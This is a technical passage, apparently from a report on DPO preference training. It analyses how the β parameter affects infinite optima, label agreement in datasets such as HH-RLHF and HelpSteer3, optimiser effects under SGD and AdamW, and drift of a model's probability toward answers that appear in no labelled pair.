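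The second assumption is the more doubtful one. Fisch and colleagues argue that it is closer to reality than it looks, because datasets usually have one or at most a few judgments per pair, while the models have billions of parameters, far more than there are pairs. But billions of shared parameters are not the same as one parameter for each answer. A gradient step that widens the margin on one pair also changes the margins on others. (The proposition also leaves open where the probability taken from rejected answers goes, which need not be to the preferred ones.)

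### When pairs share parameters

Sharing is easiest to analyse in a *log-linear* policy. It describes each answer by a list of numbers φ(y), its features, and has one weight per feature:

log π(y) = θ · φ(y) − log Z(θ),

where θ is the list of weights, the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy is the same kind of model with weights θ_ref. When one subtracts the log-ratio of one answer from that of another, the Z terms cancel and leave

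h = v · x, with v = θ − θ_ref and x = φ(y_w) − φ(y_l).

The DPO loss on the dataset is then the sum of log(1 + e^(−β v·x)) over all pairs. This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to differences between answers. Training starts at v = 0.

The data are *separable* if some v makes v · x positive for every pair at once, so that a single change to the weights favours every preferred answer. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that in this case gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the loss to 0, while the weights and the margin on every example go to infinity. If u is a direction that separates the data, then moving along u from any finite v widens every margin and lowers every term of the loss, so the gradient can't be zero there. But gradient descent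 on a smooth loss like this one always drives the gradient to 0, which can happen here only as the margins go to infinity.

β doesn't enter into this. Multiplying every x by β leaves separable data separable, because it does not change the sign of any margin. It does not even change the direction in which the weights end up. Soudry and colleagues show that the weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps and that their direction converges to the *maximum-margin* solution, the one that puts the closest example as far as possible from the boundary. Zhao stresses the same distinction between the scale of the weights, which diverges, and their direction, which converges. The limiting direction is specific to gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that Adam changes it. The absence of a finite minimum is a property of the loss, so a different optimiser cannot remove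 it.

When the loss is instead strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, gradient descent converges to a single finite minimum, as *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) summarises. For DPO, β then scales that minimum as usual.

Some datasets fall between these two cases. Soudry and colleagues mention work by Ji and Telgarsky on data that are not separable but still send the weights to infinity. Preference data can easily be like this. If a and b have each beaten the other once and both have beaten c, no policy can give all four judgments a positive margin, but the margins over c still diverge. A finite minimum exists exactly when no change of weights helps some pairs without hurting any. For a tabular policy, this means that every win has a return chain.

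### What sharing changes

In a *bag-of-words* model, sharing can restore β's regularizing effect. The model gives each word a weight and ignores word order. Fisch and colleagues use it elsewhere in their analysis. For answers of equal length, it is log-linear in the sense above, and x is the difference in how often each word appears in the two answers.

Imagine 1,000 different pairs in which the two answers are identical except that one has "please" where the other has "now". Labellers judge each pair once and choose "please" 800 times. Every pair has an empirical preference probability of 0 or 1, so a tabular policy would have 1,000 infinite targets, 200 of them in favour of "now". But the bag-of-words model has only one margin for all the pairs, the margin of "please" over "now", and its loss is lowest at

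h* = (1/β) · log(800/200) = 1.39/β.

A thousand judgments of a single pair would have given exactly this result. Because the model pools the pairs, β works normally here even though nobody judged any pair twice.

If we give each pair its own feature, present only in the preferred answer, the model can tell the pairs apart and the data become separable. The model can then use the new weights to fit the 200 exceptions individually, and every margin diverges.

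More generally, if the vectors x for the different pairs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then some v satisfies v · x = 1 for every pair, and the data are separable. Reversing a label only changes the sign of one x, which preserves linear independence, so the data would be separable under any labelling, including a random one. Linear independence requires at least as many weights as pairs, which is probably why Fisch and colleagues compare the number of parameters with the number of pairs. But having enough weights doesn't guarantee independence. In the example with "please" and "now", adding a million weights for words that never occur in the data would leave the optimum where it was.

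Language models are not log-linear, which limits how far the theorem on separable data applies to them. In a log-linear policy, both answers share one normalising constant, which cancels in h. A language model normalises again at every token. After the first token at which two answers differ, the constants depend on different preceding text, so they don't cancel. So h is not a linear function of the weights, even if training changes only the final layer. Soudry and colleagues extend their result to one weight layer of a deep network, but only in a restricted setting.

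Margins in a language model also may not be able to keep growing. With a log-linear policy, doubling v doubles every margin, so if some v makes every margin positive, scaling it up makes them all grow without limit. Doubling the change in a transformer's weights may not double the margins. For divergence, a language model therefore needs more than a positive margin for every preferred answer. It also needs a path through its parameters along which all the margins grow without limit. If such a path exists, the second half of the proof of Proposition 1 applies unchanged, and the loss has no finite minimum at any β.

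## How close do real datasets and trained models come to this case?

When a dataset has one judgment per pair and one pair per prompt, only parameters shared across prompts can keep the DPO optimum finite. Whether this matters in practice depends on how developers collect labels and how closely trained models fit them.

### How many judgments each pair gets

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected HH-RLHF, an early and much-used preference dataset, from conversations between crowdworkers and language models, as they describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At each turn, the worker saw two replies, picked the more helpful one and continued the conversation from it. In separate conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, workers picked the more harmful reply. Each pair therefore has a single judgment. A conversation yields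 about four comparisons, but no two share a prompt, because each prompt is the whole conversation so far.

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts, generated four answers to each with different models, and had GPT-4, instead of people, score the four together. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used these scores to make one pair per prompt for DPO training. The answer with the highest average score was preferred, and a random one of the other three was rejected. Using all six possible pairs would not have made the fit finite for a tabular policy, because one judge's scores amount to a ranking.

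HelpSteer3-Preference has more judgments, but its final labels leave out most of the disagreement. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people rate each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no 0. They kept the three ratings closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. Suppose five people give −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2. The three closest ratings are −2, −2 and −1, so the overall label is −2, which omits the two votes for the second answer. The target margin would be log(3/2)/β, or 0.41/β, with all five votes, but it is infinite with the overall label alone.

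| Dataset | Judge | Judgments per pair | Pairs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | One crowdworker | 1 | 1 |
| UltraFeedback, as used for Zephyr | GPT-4 | 1 | 1 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three to five people | 3 to 5, merged into 1 label | 1 |

These datasets are typical in this respect. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) noted in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of datasets at the time had a single rater or published only the merged label.

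### How often labellers disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual votes behind two datasets previously released with only merged labels. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Both figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, so the share with at least one dissenting vote is probably higher.

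Merging and filtering ratings makes labellers appear to agree much more than this. Cohen's κ, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Zhang and colleagues report a κ of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2 before filtering. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, calculated after they removed outlying ratings and the pairs with the widest disagreement. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes the same change within one project, where agreement was low at first but κ for helpfulness scores reached 0.71 after the developers kept only the three closest ratings and removed annotators they did not trust.

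Zhang and colleagues examined samples of the split pairs and found that differences in taste or in how people read the prompt played a part in over 75% of disagreements, so most of the disagreement was not carelessness. Length alone was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For such pairs, the true p is well inside the range where β works, and the target is infinite only because of how the dataset records the votes.

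Keeping every vote as a separate training example would therefore help with the split pairs, but not with pairs where all the annotators happened to agree.

Other projects measure how often two people agree on a pair, and they find similar disagreement. For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between their own researchers and the crowdworkers, even after dropping comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed more often on narrower questions. They agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall label, but when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety.

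An average like this does not show how many pairs are near-deterministic. If every pair had the same p, 63% agreement would mean p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63, so p would be about 0.75 and the true target about 1.1/β. But agreement would also be 63% if one answer were certain to win in 26% of pairs and the other 74% were coin flips. Then about a quarter of the true targets would be infinite and the rest would be 0.

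Telling these possibilities apart requires many votes on the same pair. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show two pairs of summaries with such votes, one split 11 to 11 and the other unanimous. Real pairs evidently differ a lot in p, although two examples aren't enough to tell how common each type is. Even a unanimous vote doesn't establish certainty, since 22 people would all choose the same answer about 10% of the time at p = 0.9.

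### Labels that more judgments would not change

Chen and colleagues warn against confusing a deterministic preference with a single person's vote. Asking more people remedies the problem of having only one vote, but it doesn't help when the preference is deterministic, because every further judgment would be the same.

Mathematics provides the clearest deterministic preferences. In *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions to each problem in the MATH training set and labelled each solution correct or incorrect. In DPO pairs built from such labels, a correct solution always beats an incorrect one. An automatic checker that compares final answers would give the same verdict every time, even when it was wrong, so its mistakes would not produce the disagreement between labels that makes a target finite.

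Forming more pairs from each problem doesn't help either. Eight solutions to a problem give up to 16 pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, but the correct one wins every pair. Ford's condition from the previous section therefore fails for every problem that contributes a pair, so a tabular policy has no finite optimum at any β.

DPO still improved some models in experiments by Oh and colleagues, who used it as a baseline. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 38.8% to 47.9% and that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 43.6% to 45.6%. It made almost no difference to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which stayed at about 29.7%. Training on a loss with no finite minimum can improve a model if it stops at a good point.

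Oh and colleagues also found that the updates for correct and incorrect solutions opposed each other more strongly on MATH than the updates for preferred and rejected answers did on HH-RLHF. They attribute this to the intermediate steps that two solutions to the same problem often share. Because of this overlap, raising the probability of one solution and lowering that of the other pulls the weights in nearly opposite directions. In the log-linear model of the previous section, the shared steps make the difference vector x short. The margin then grows more slowly for a given change in the weights, but it can still grow without limit.

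A single AI judge gives nearly deterministic labels for a different reason. If p is taken over everyone who might use the model, GPT-4's verdict is one opinion among many. But if p is taken over repeated queries to GPT-4, it is close to 0 or 1 whenever GPT-4 is consistent, and developers try to make it consistent. Cui and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-4 written criteria for each score and had it score all four answers at once, partly to reduce randomness.

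A judge can be consistent even when people disagree with it. Cui and colleagues asked three people to compare 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, and to mark each as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with an individual annotator 59.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random answers. The annotators agreed with one another between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. GPT-4 therefore predicted one person's choice about as well as another person did, but asking it again would probably not reveal the disagreement among people.

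### Two meanings of accuracy

Reports on whether DPO-trained models fit their labels appear to contradict each other, largely because they measure different things. *Reward accuracy* is the share of pairs with a positive log-ratio margin h, which means training has moved the odds towards the preferred answer. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one.

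Both come from the same numbers. Write c for the reference policy's log-odds in favour of the rejected answer, c = log(π_ref(y_l) / π_ref(y_w)). Then

log(π(y_w) / π(y_l)) = h − c.

Reward accuracy counts a pair as correct when h is above 0, and ranking accuracy when h is at least c. If the reference policy already prefers the wrong answer, training can widen the margin for a long time before the ranking changes.

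Suppose c is 10 and β is 0.1. A margin of 5 counts as correct for reward accuracy and lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.474, but the rejected answer is still e^5, or about 150, times as probable as the preferred one. The ranking doesn't reverse until the loss falls to 0.313, or to 0.0067 if c is 50. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the ranking is right if and only if the loss on the pair is at most −log σ(βc).

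Values of c this large are plausible for ordinary text because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer and each extra token has a probability of about 0.37, or a log-probability of about −1, the extra tokens add about 50 to c. Ranking accuracy therefore depends partly on length, and some pairs count as errors because the preferred answer is long rather than because the preference is wrong.

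### What trained models have reached

The best-known report of a near-complete fit concerns Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Tunstall and colleagues trained it with DPO at β = 0.1 and found perfect accuracy on the training set after one epoch. This was almost certainly reward accuracy, the metric recorded by the training library they used. They still trained the final model for three epochs.

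Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy and got much lower numbers. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. On one validation set, a DPO-trained Zephyr model ranked 42% correctly, or 54% after adjustment for length. By their calculation, a model at the exact optimum would have reached between 90% and 100% without the adjustment, depending on β. (The formula breaks down when every rater agrees, so they replaced a share of 1 with a number slightly below it.)

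Some of the gap between the two reports could come from testing on new data, but Chen and colleagues also looked at training pairs. They trained three models, the largest being Llama 2 7B, on HH-RLHF. In a five-epoch run with Pythia 2.8B, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly when the held-out loss was lowest. Meanwhile, the loss on most training pairs kept falling and their margins kept growing. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the held-out loss had begun to rise.

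The two reports are compatible because a model can give every training pair a positive margin and still rank many of them wrongly if their margins don't yet exceed c. Low ranking accuracy is evidence that training stopped far from the optimum, but it is weak evidence about whether a finite optimum exists. These models are small and two or three years old, so their percentages may not apply to current models, though the relation between h and c holds for any model.

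Large gaps can also do harm well before training converges. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters for at most one epoch. On 62,600 UltraFeedback pairs, larger gaps in log-likelihood between better and worse answers did not reliably produce better output. With DPO, very large gaps could lower the model's chance of beating a competitor, especially after 1,000 steps, which is about halfway through the data at 32 pairs per step.

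### Can similar prompts stand in for repeated judgments?

The main objection to applying the infinite-optimum argument to language models is that no pair is isolated. If labellers disagree about whether a longer answer is better, their votes will conflict across thousands of prompts even though each pair has only one vote. A model that treats length the same way for every prompt would pool those votes into one finite preference, as the bag-of-words model did with "please" and "now".

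The best evidence for pooling comes from the reward models that Bai and colleagues trained on the HH-RLHF comparisons. These models score each answer and are trained with the same loss as DPO, with the difference in scores in place of βh. Although each pair had only one judgment, the models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. When their scores implied a 75% chance that one answer would win, it won about 75% of the time on held-out pairs. Models trained on a mixture of helpful and harmless data were slightly underconfident. The models had up to 52 billion parameters, so having far more parameters than pairs doesn't by itself drive predictions to certainty.

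However, Bai and colleagues typically trained their reward models for a single epoch, which gives a model little chance to memorise individual pairs. The good calibration could therefore be because pooling keeps the optimum finite or because training stopped before the scores could grow. They also tested calibration on held-out pairs, whereas the infinite-optimum argument is about margins on training pairs.

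In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one on the majority label for each MultiPref pair and the other on all the individual votes. On held-out pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the first model gave the winning answer an average probability of 0.79 and the second 0.67. Including the dissenting votes made the model less confident even about pairs on which people agreed, so votes on one pair affect predictions for another. But both models were about as decisive on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs that did not. Pooling information across pairs gave the models moderate confidence overall but did not recover the true p of each pair.

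Zephyr's perfect training accuracy is the strongest evidence against the objection. If conflicting labels on similar prompts had forced the model to compromise, some training pairs would have kept a negative margin. None did, so a model of that size could fit all the labels at once. This removes the most obvious obstacle to the margins growing without limit, but it does not prove that they all could have. The result may depend on the judge, since one AI model's labels are probably more consistent across prompts than those of a crowd of people.

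Sharing parameters also doesn't limit margins when the labels never conflict. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network with DPO on four prompts and ten possible answers, with labels from an ideal annotator who always preferred the right answer. Over 500 epochs, the probability of the rejected answers fell towards 0, even though all four prompts shared the same weights.

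The objection is therefore strongest for human labels on matters of taste, and weakest for correctness labels and a consistent AI judge. A direct test would train DPO for many epochs on human labels at several values of β and record the margins on the training pairs. The margins should level off at heights proportional to 1/β if pooling keeps the optimum finite, and keep growing at every β if it does not. Chen and colleagues came closest to this test with a five-epoch run on HH-RLHF. Margins grew throughout for most pairs, but not for those that the model ranked correctly at first and later got wrong, which suggests that some labels conflict.

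## What does beta change when training stops early?

Fisch and colleagues write that even when the loss is lowest at an infinite margin, β "can limit the speed at which the optimizer reaches the degenerate solution", though it cannot change which solution the optimiser approaches. In practice the speed often matters more, because developers typically run DPO for one to a few epochs and stop well short of that solution. Lowering β can either increase or decrease how far the model has moved by then.

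### How fast the margin grows

Take a pair that one answer always wins. The slope of its loss with respect to the margin h is

−β · σ(−βh).

β appears here twice, with opposite effects. As the factor in front, a larger β makes each push on the margin stronger. Inside the sigmoid, a larger β makes the push fade sooner, since σ(−βh) drops towards 0 once βh is well above 0.

Training changes the model's weights rather than h itself. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, one step raises h by about η · g² · β · σ(−βh), where g is the length of the gradient of h with respect to the weights. The quantity c = ηg² therefore measures how sensitive the margin is to a training step. If c stays constant, then after t steps

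dh/dt = c · β · σ(−βh).

Writing u for βh turns this into (1 + e^u) du = cβ² dt. Integrating from h = 0, where training starts, gives

βh + e^(βh) − 1 = cβ²t.

While βh is small, the left-hand side is about 2βh, so h is about cβt/2 and grows in proportion to β. Once βh is large, the exponential dominates and h is about (1/β) · log(cβ²t), which generally shrinks as β grows. The table shows the margin at ct = 10,000. It also includes a pair whose preferred answer wins only 80% of the time, so its loss has a finite minimum.

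| β | h, one answer always wins | βh | Loss on that pair | h, preferred answer wins 80% | Margin at the minimum for the 80% pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.691 | 3 | 1,386 |
| 0.01 | 44 | 0.44 | 0.496 | 27 | 139 |
| 0.03 | 69 | 2.1 | 0.119 | 38 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 4.6 | 0.010 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 9 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

These figures come from an idealised calculation with one pair, constant sensitivity and plain gradient descent, but they show that drift need not fall as β rises. The margin peaks at a β of about 0.03. Differentiating the equation with respect to β shows that, for a given ct, the margin is widest where βh = 2. The corresponding β is about 2.9/√(ct), so training four times as long halves the β at which the model drifts furthest.

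The speed limit that Fisch and colleagues mention is severe at large β. Reaching a margin of 50 requires ct to be about 15,000 at β = 0.1, but about 5 × 10^21 at β = 1. Late in training, doubling the number of steps adds only (log 2)/β to the margin. This multiplies the odds between the two answers by 2^(1/β), which is 2 at β = 1 and about 1,000 at β = 0.1. A large β therefore makes plain gradient descent much more tolerant of overtraining, although it does not limit how large the margin can eventually become.

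A very small β also keeps the model near the reference, but only because training has barely begun. At β = 0.001, the 80% pair has reached a margin of 3, far short of its target of 1,386. The pair in which one answer always wins has reached 5, only 1.7 times as far, although its target is infinite. At β = 1, the 80% pair's margin has settled at the value that minimizes its loss, while the other pair's margin is still growing. The difference between finite and infinite targets therefore has a large effect only when training continues past the early phase.

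If the learning rate changes during training, as it usually does, ct becomes g² times the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Under plain gradient descent, doubling every learning rate has the same effect as doubling the number of steps. A schedule that decays to zero also fixes this sum for the run, so the margin stops at a finite value even when the loss has no finite minimum.

No single stopping time suits every preference pair. In the bag-of-words model, the probability of a preferred answer can fall even as its margin over the rejected answer grows, and Fisch and colleagues find that it falls faster when the two answers are similar. They argue that stopping early enough to limit this drop can leave pairs with more distinct answers underfitted. β doesn't remove this conflict, because every pair has the same β.

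### A sweep with plain gradient descent

Kruzhilov, in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured a similar rise and fall in a language model. The experiments fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3-Preference for six epochs, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is plain gradient descent on small batches. The learning rate stayed the same across values of β. The first comparison used five random seeds and four values of β. The final reverse KL per token was 0.04 at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. (Kruzhilov calls this the forward KL, but it averages over the trained model's outputs.)

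A finer sweep covered 14 values of β, with between one and five seeds for each. This is a selection of the results, with margins averaged over held-out pairs:

| β | Mean margin | Reverse KL per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.003 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 0.02 |

Training starts at h = 0, where the slope is exactly −β/2, so the factor of β in front should make the first gradients proportional to β. Kruzhilov's measurements confirm this. When β varied by a factor of 20, the size of the first gradients divided by β varied by only about 2%.

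At first, the run with β = 0.01 moved further from the reference than the run with β = 0.002, but after the third epoch the β = 0.002 run overtook it. The equation for h predicts such a crossover, because the β that gives the widest margin decreases as the number of steps grows.

Kruzhilov explains the peak with a stopping rule rather than with elapsed time. Suppose that a pair effectively stops moving once the slope of its loss is smaller than some tolerance τ. (This τ is unrelated to the τ that some papers write for β.) The tolerance is a rough stand-in for the noise in SGD, the decay of the learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting β · σ(−βh) equal to τ gives

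h = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1), for β above 2τ.

This margin is widest when β is about 4.6τ. When β is 2τ or less, the initial slope of β/2 is already within the tolerance, so the model should never leave the reference policy. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. The observed peak at β between 0.0025 and 0.003 implies that τ is about 0.0006 and that the dead zone lies below a β of about 0.0012.

The formula describes the shape of the sweep fairly well, but it is not an independent prediction, since Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same runs. It also overestimates the peak margin, giving about 460 for a single pair when the measured mean was 152, so Kruzhilov fitted a separate scale factor. The policy still moved in the dead zone, where the KL at β = 0.001 was 0.35, higher than the 0.29 measured at β = 0.02.

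The time-course equation avoids this problem by allowing slow growth at any positive β, but it overestimates the relative margin at β = 0.0005. When its peak is set at the observed β, it predicts a margin there that is 37% of the peak margin, whereas the measured share was 11%. The error probably comes from assuming constant sensitivity. Kruzhilov's rough estimates of g rose by about 40% to 50% during the first epoch, which would roughly double c. A run therefore speeds up once its margin starts to grow, while one with a tiny β stays slow for longer.

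Most developers set β far above this peak. At the common default of 0.1, the model in this sweep would have been above the peak, where raising β reduces drift, as the usual advice says. But the peak's position depends on the training set-up, and a lower learning rate or a much shorter run would move it towards larger β.

### How AdamW changes the picture

Most DPO training uses AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, rather than SGD. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average of recent gradients and divides it by a running estimate of their typical size. Multiplying every gradient by β multiplies both quantities by β, so the β in front of the DPO gradient cancels. The cancellation isn't exact because AdamW adds a small constant, usually 10^(−8), to the denominator for numerical stability.

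Kruzhilov estimated that, at the start of training, that constant halves the update at a β of about 7 × 10^(−7) for Qwen3-4B and about 10^(−5) for Mamba-2. For β between 0.01 and 0.2, the cancellation is practically complete. This is consistent with Kruzhilov's AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, where Qwen3-4B stayed close to its starting point at β = 10^(−6) and below but learned clearly at 0.001. A dead zone still exists under AdamW, but at values of β that hardly anyone would choose.

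Removing the factor in front makes the effect of β simpler. With plain gradient descent, dividing the DPO loss by β does the same job, and the equation for a pair that one answer always wins becomes

βh + e^(βh) − 1 = cβt.

For ct = 1,000, the margin is now 443 at β = 0.001, 218 at β = 0.01, 46 at β = 0.1 and 7 at β = 1. A smaller β always means more drift, as users expect, with no peak at an intermediate β.

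Kruzhilov proposes training on this divided loss, with a constant subtracted so that the loss is 0 at h = 0. Developers could then change β without changing the size of the first update. In a comparison on HelpSteer3-Preference with eight seeds, Kruzhilov multiplied the learning rate by β to compensate for the division and found no statistically significant difference from ordinary DPO, as expected, because the two versions should make the same updates. The divided loss has the same minimisers as the DPO loss, so it doesn't create a finite optimum where DPO has none.

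AdamW differs slightly from this divided loss because it can also cancel part of the sigmoid's effect on the gradient. With a single pair in the dataset, the gradient would shrink as βh grew, but AdamW would divide it by a shrinking estimate of its size, so the margin could keep growing at a roughly steady speed at any β. With many pairs, β still determines how soon a pair with a wide margin loses influence relative to the others. The slow logarithmic growth under plain gradient descent is therefore a poor guide to how safe it is to continue an AdamW run.

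### A sweep that collapses at small beta

In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) varied β from 0.2 down to 0.002 and kept the learning rate at 10^(−5). For each β, they used AdamW to train all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for one epoch on about 209,000 pairs. They then averaged each model's scores on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering.

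Dutulescu and colleagues found that DPO did best at a β of about 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below that, losing almost all of its performance at 0.002. This fits the pattern expected under AdamW, where a smaller β lets the model drift further. However, they report benchmark scores rather than KL or margins, so the drift is an inference. They also swept β at only one learning rate. A lower rate might have moved the best β downwards, because the model would have moved less by the end of the epoch.

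The sweep also hints at what causes the collapse. GAW-PO modifies DPO by weakening the penalty on tokens in the rejected answer whose gradients point in a similar direction to those of preferred answers, since pushing these tokens down might damage behaviour worth keeping. GAW-PO did not collapse. Its average score was 42.0 at β = 0.1 and 47.8 at β = 0.002, which was better than ordinary DPO at any β in the sweep.

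Much of that stability did not depend on choosing the right tokens. In a control at β = 0.002, Dutulescu and colleagues gave every rejected token the same weight of 0.489, the average weight in their method, and the model still scored 45.7. With random weights that had nearly the same average, it scored 44.5. So a small β was destructive when combined with full weight on the rejected tokens, but not by itself.

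A uniform weight on the rejected log-ratio affects which updates raise the loss, as well as how large the updates are. In ordinary DPO, lowering both answers' log-ratios by the same amount leaves their difference, h, unchanged. If the rejected log-ratio is multiplied by 0.489, the same change reduces the weighted margin and raises the loss, which may explain part of the stability.

In the paper's main comparison, GAW-PO scored 0.97 points higher than DPO on average. Both used β = 0.1, but GAW-PO trained with a learning rate of 10^(−5) and DPO with 2 × 10^(−6), so the two runs were not equally aggressive. When both methods used the higher rate in the sweep, they behaved similarly at large β. Some of GAW-PO's lead may therefore have come from its learning rate rather than its loss.

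### Why papers disagree about the direction

Dutulescu and colleagues describe a large β as holding the model near the reference and a small one as aggressive optimisation, but Kruzhilov's smallest values of β produced some of the least drift. Both can be right, because the two experiments used different optimisers and covered different parts of the curve of drift against β. Under SGD, β will appear to push the model away from the reference in a sweep entirely below the peak, and to hold it near the reference in a sweep entirely above the peak. Under AdamW, β should appear to hold the model near the reference across the usual range.

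The apparent effect of β can also reverse depending on which quantity is plotted. In the idealised example with ct = 10,000, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers the loss from 0.010 to 0.0001 and doubles βh from 4.6 to 9.2, but shrinks the margin h from 46 to 9. Training software commonly logs βh as the "reward margin", so a researcher who looks at that curve or at the loss will see a larger β produce stronger learning, while one who measures h or KL will see the model stay closer to its starting point.

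Kruzhilov found two SGD runs on UltraFeedback with similar losses but very different KL. One used β = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.001, and the other used β = 0.02 with half that learning rate. From the first epoch onwards, their average validation losses differed by at most about 0.005, but after six epochs the first had a KL per token of 0.81 and the second 0.28. By the scaling rule described earlier, half the β with twice the margin gives the same loss.

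The run with less drift also gave better answers on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Its length-adjusted win rate was 62%, against 49% for the other run, with the AI model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as judge. On HelpSteer3-Preference, a similar pair of runs had almost equal validation losses but a tenfold difference in KL.

The losses don't always coincide when the learning rate varies inversely with β. On HH-RLHF, Kruzhilov's two runs differed in validation loss by up to 0.03, and their training losses stayed apart. In the idealised equation, βh follows the same path when ηβ² is equal, but these pairs of runs had equal ηβ, which may be why the match is only approximate. Noise and changes in sensitivity then determine how closely the losses converge.

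### Choosing beta with the learning rate and the number of steps

If β is copied from another project but the optimiser, learning rate schedule or number of steps is different, the model can end up much closer to the reference or much further from it than in the original project. The number of epochs matters especially when labels are near-deterministic or sparse, because extra steps may push the margins further towards infinity.

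It therefore makes sense to search over β and the learning rate together. Under SGD, a developer who halves β can double the learning rate to keep the first update the same size, which makes it easier to see how the shape of the sigmoid affects training. Under AdamW, the size of the first update hardly changes with β in the usual range, so doubling the learning rate would only make the updates larger.

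The DPO loss cannot serve as the score in such a search. Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback runs would have looked equally good by that measure, and a larger β can lower the loss without any further change in the model. Held-out quality is a better criterion. The margin h, without the factor β, takes almost no extra computation and is comparable across runs on the same pairs. It doesn't determine the KL, though, so a developer who cares about total drift also has to estimate the KL from answers sampled from the trained model. If the project has a fixed KL limit, measuring the KL at intervals and stopping at the limit is more reliable than relying on β to enforce it.

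The best β also depends on how misleading the training data are. Fisch and colleagues built training sets of 30,000 pairs for a summarisation task, with the longer summary winning between 20% and 80% of the time. A separate reward model, which tended to favour longer summaries, labelled the pairs and later scored the results. They tried seven values of β from 0.01 to 100, each with 10,000 steps and the same learning rate, and chose among them using validation data. The best β for DPO was higher when longer summaries won less often in the training set, where the data were most misleading about the reward model's overall preferences. This is consistent with a larger β limiting how much of the misleading pattern the model learned before training stopped.

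## Why does beta not constrain answers that are absent from the data?

The infinite margins in the earlier sections come from labels that never conflict. A different problem remains even when labellers disagree and every margin has a finite target. As the worked pair in the first section showed, the DPO loss doesn't depend on the total probability of the two labelled answers. It also doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among other answers. An *off-data response* is an answer that appears in no labelled pair for its prompt, and nearly every string a language model could write is one.

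### One ratio, many policies

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 under the reference policy. Labellers compared the first answer with the second many times and chose the first in 10 of every 11 judgments. Nobody judged the third. At β = 1, the loss is lowest when h is log 10, which means the policy gives the first answer ten times as often as the second. Both trained policies below do this.

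| Policy | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Margin h | Reverse KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 2.30 | 0.37 |
| Policy B | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.989 | 2.30 | 1.54 |

Policies A and B both have the lowest possible loss. Yet policy B gives the preferred answer 1% of the time and the unjudged answer almost always. Its reverse KL is close to the largest possible value here, log 5 (about 1.61).

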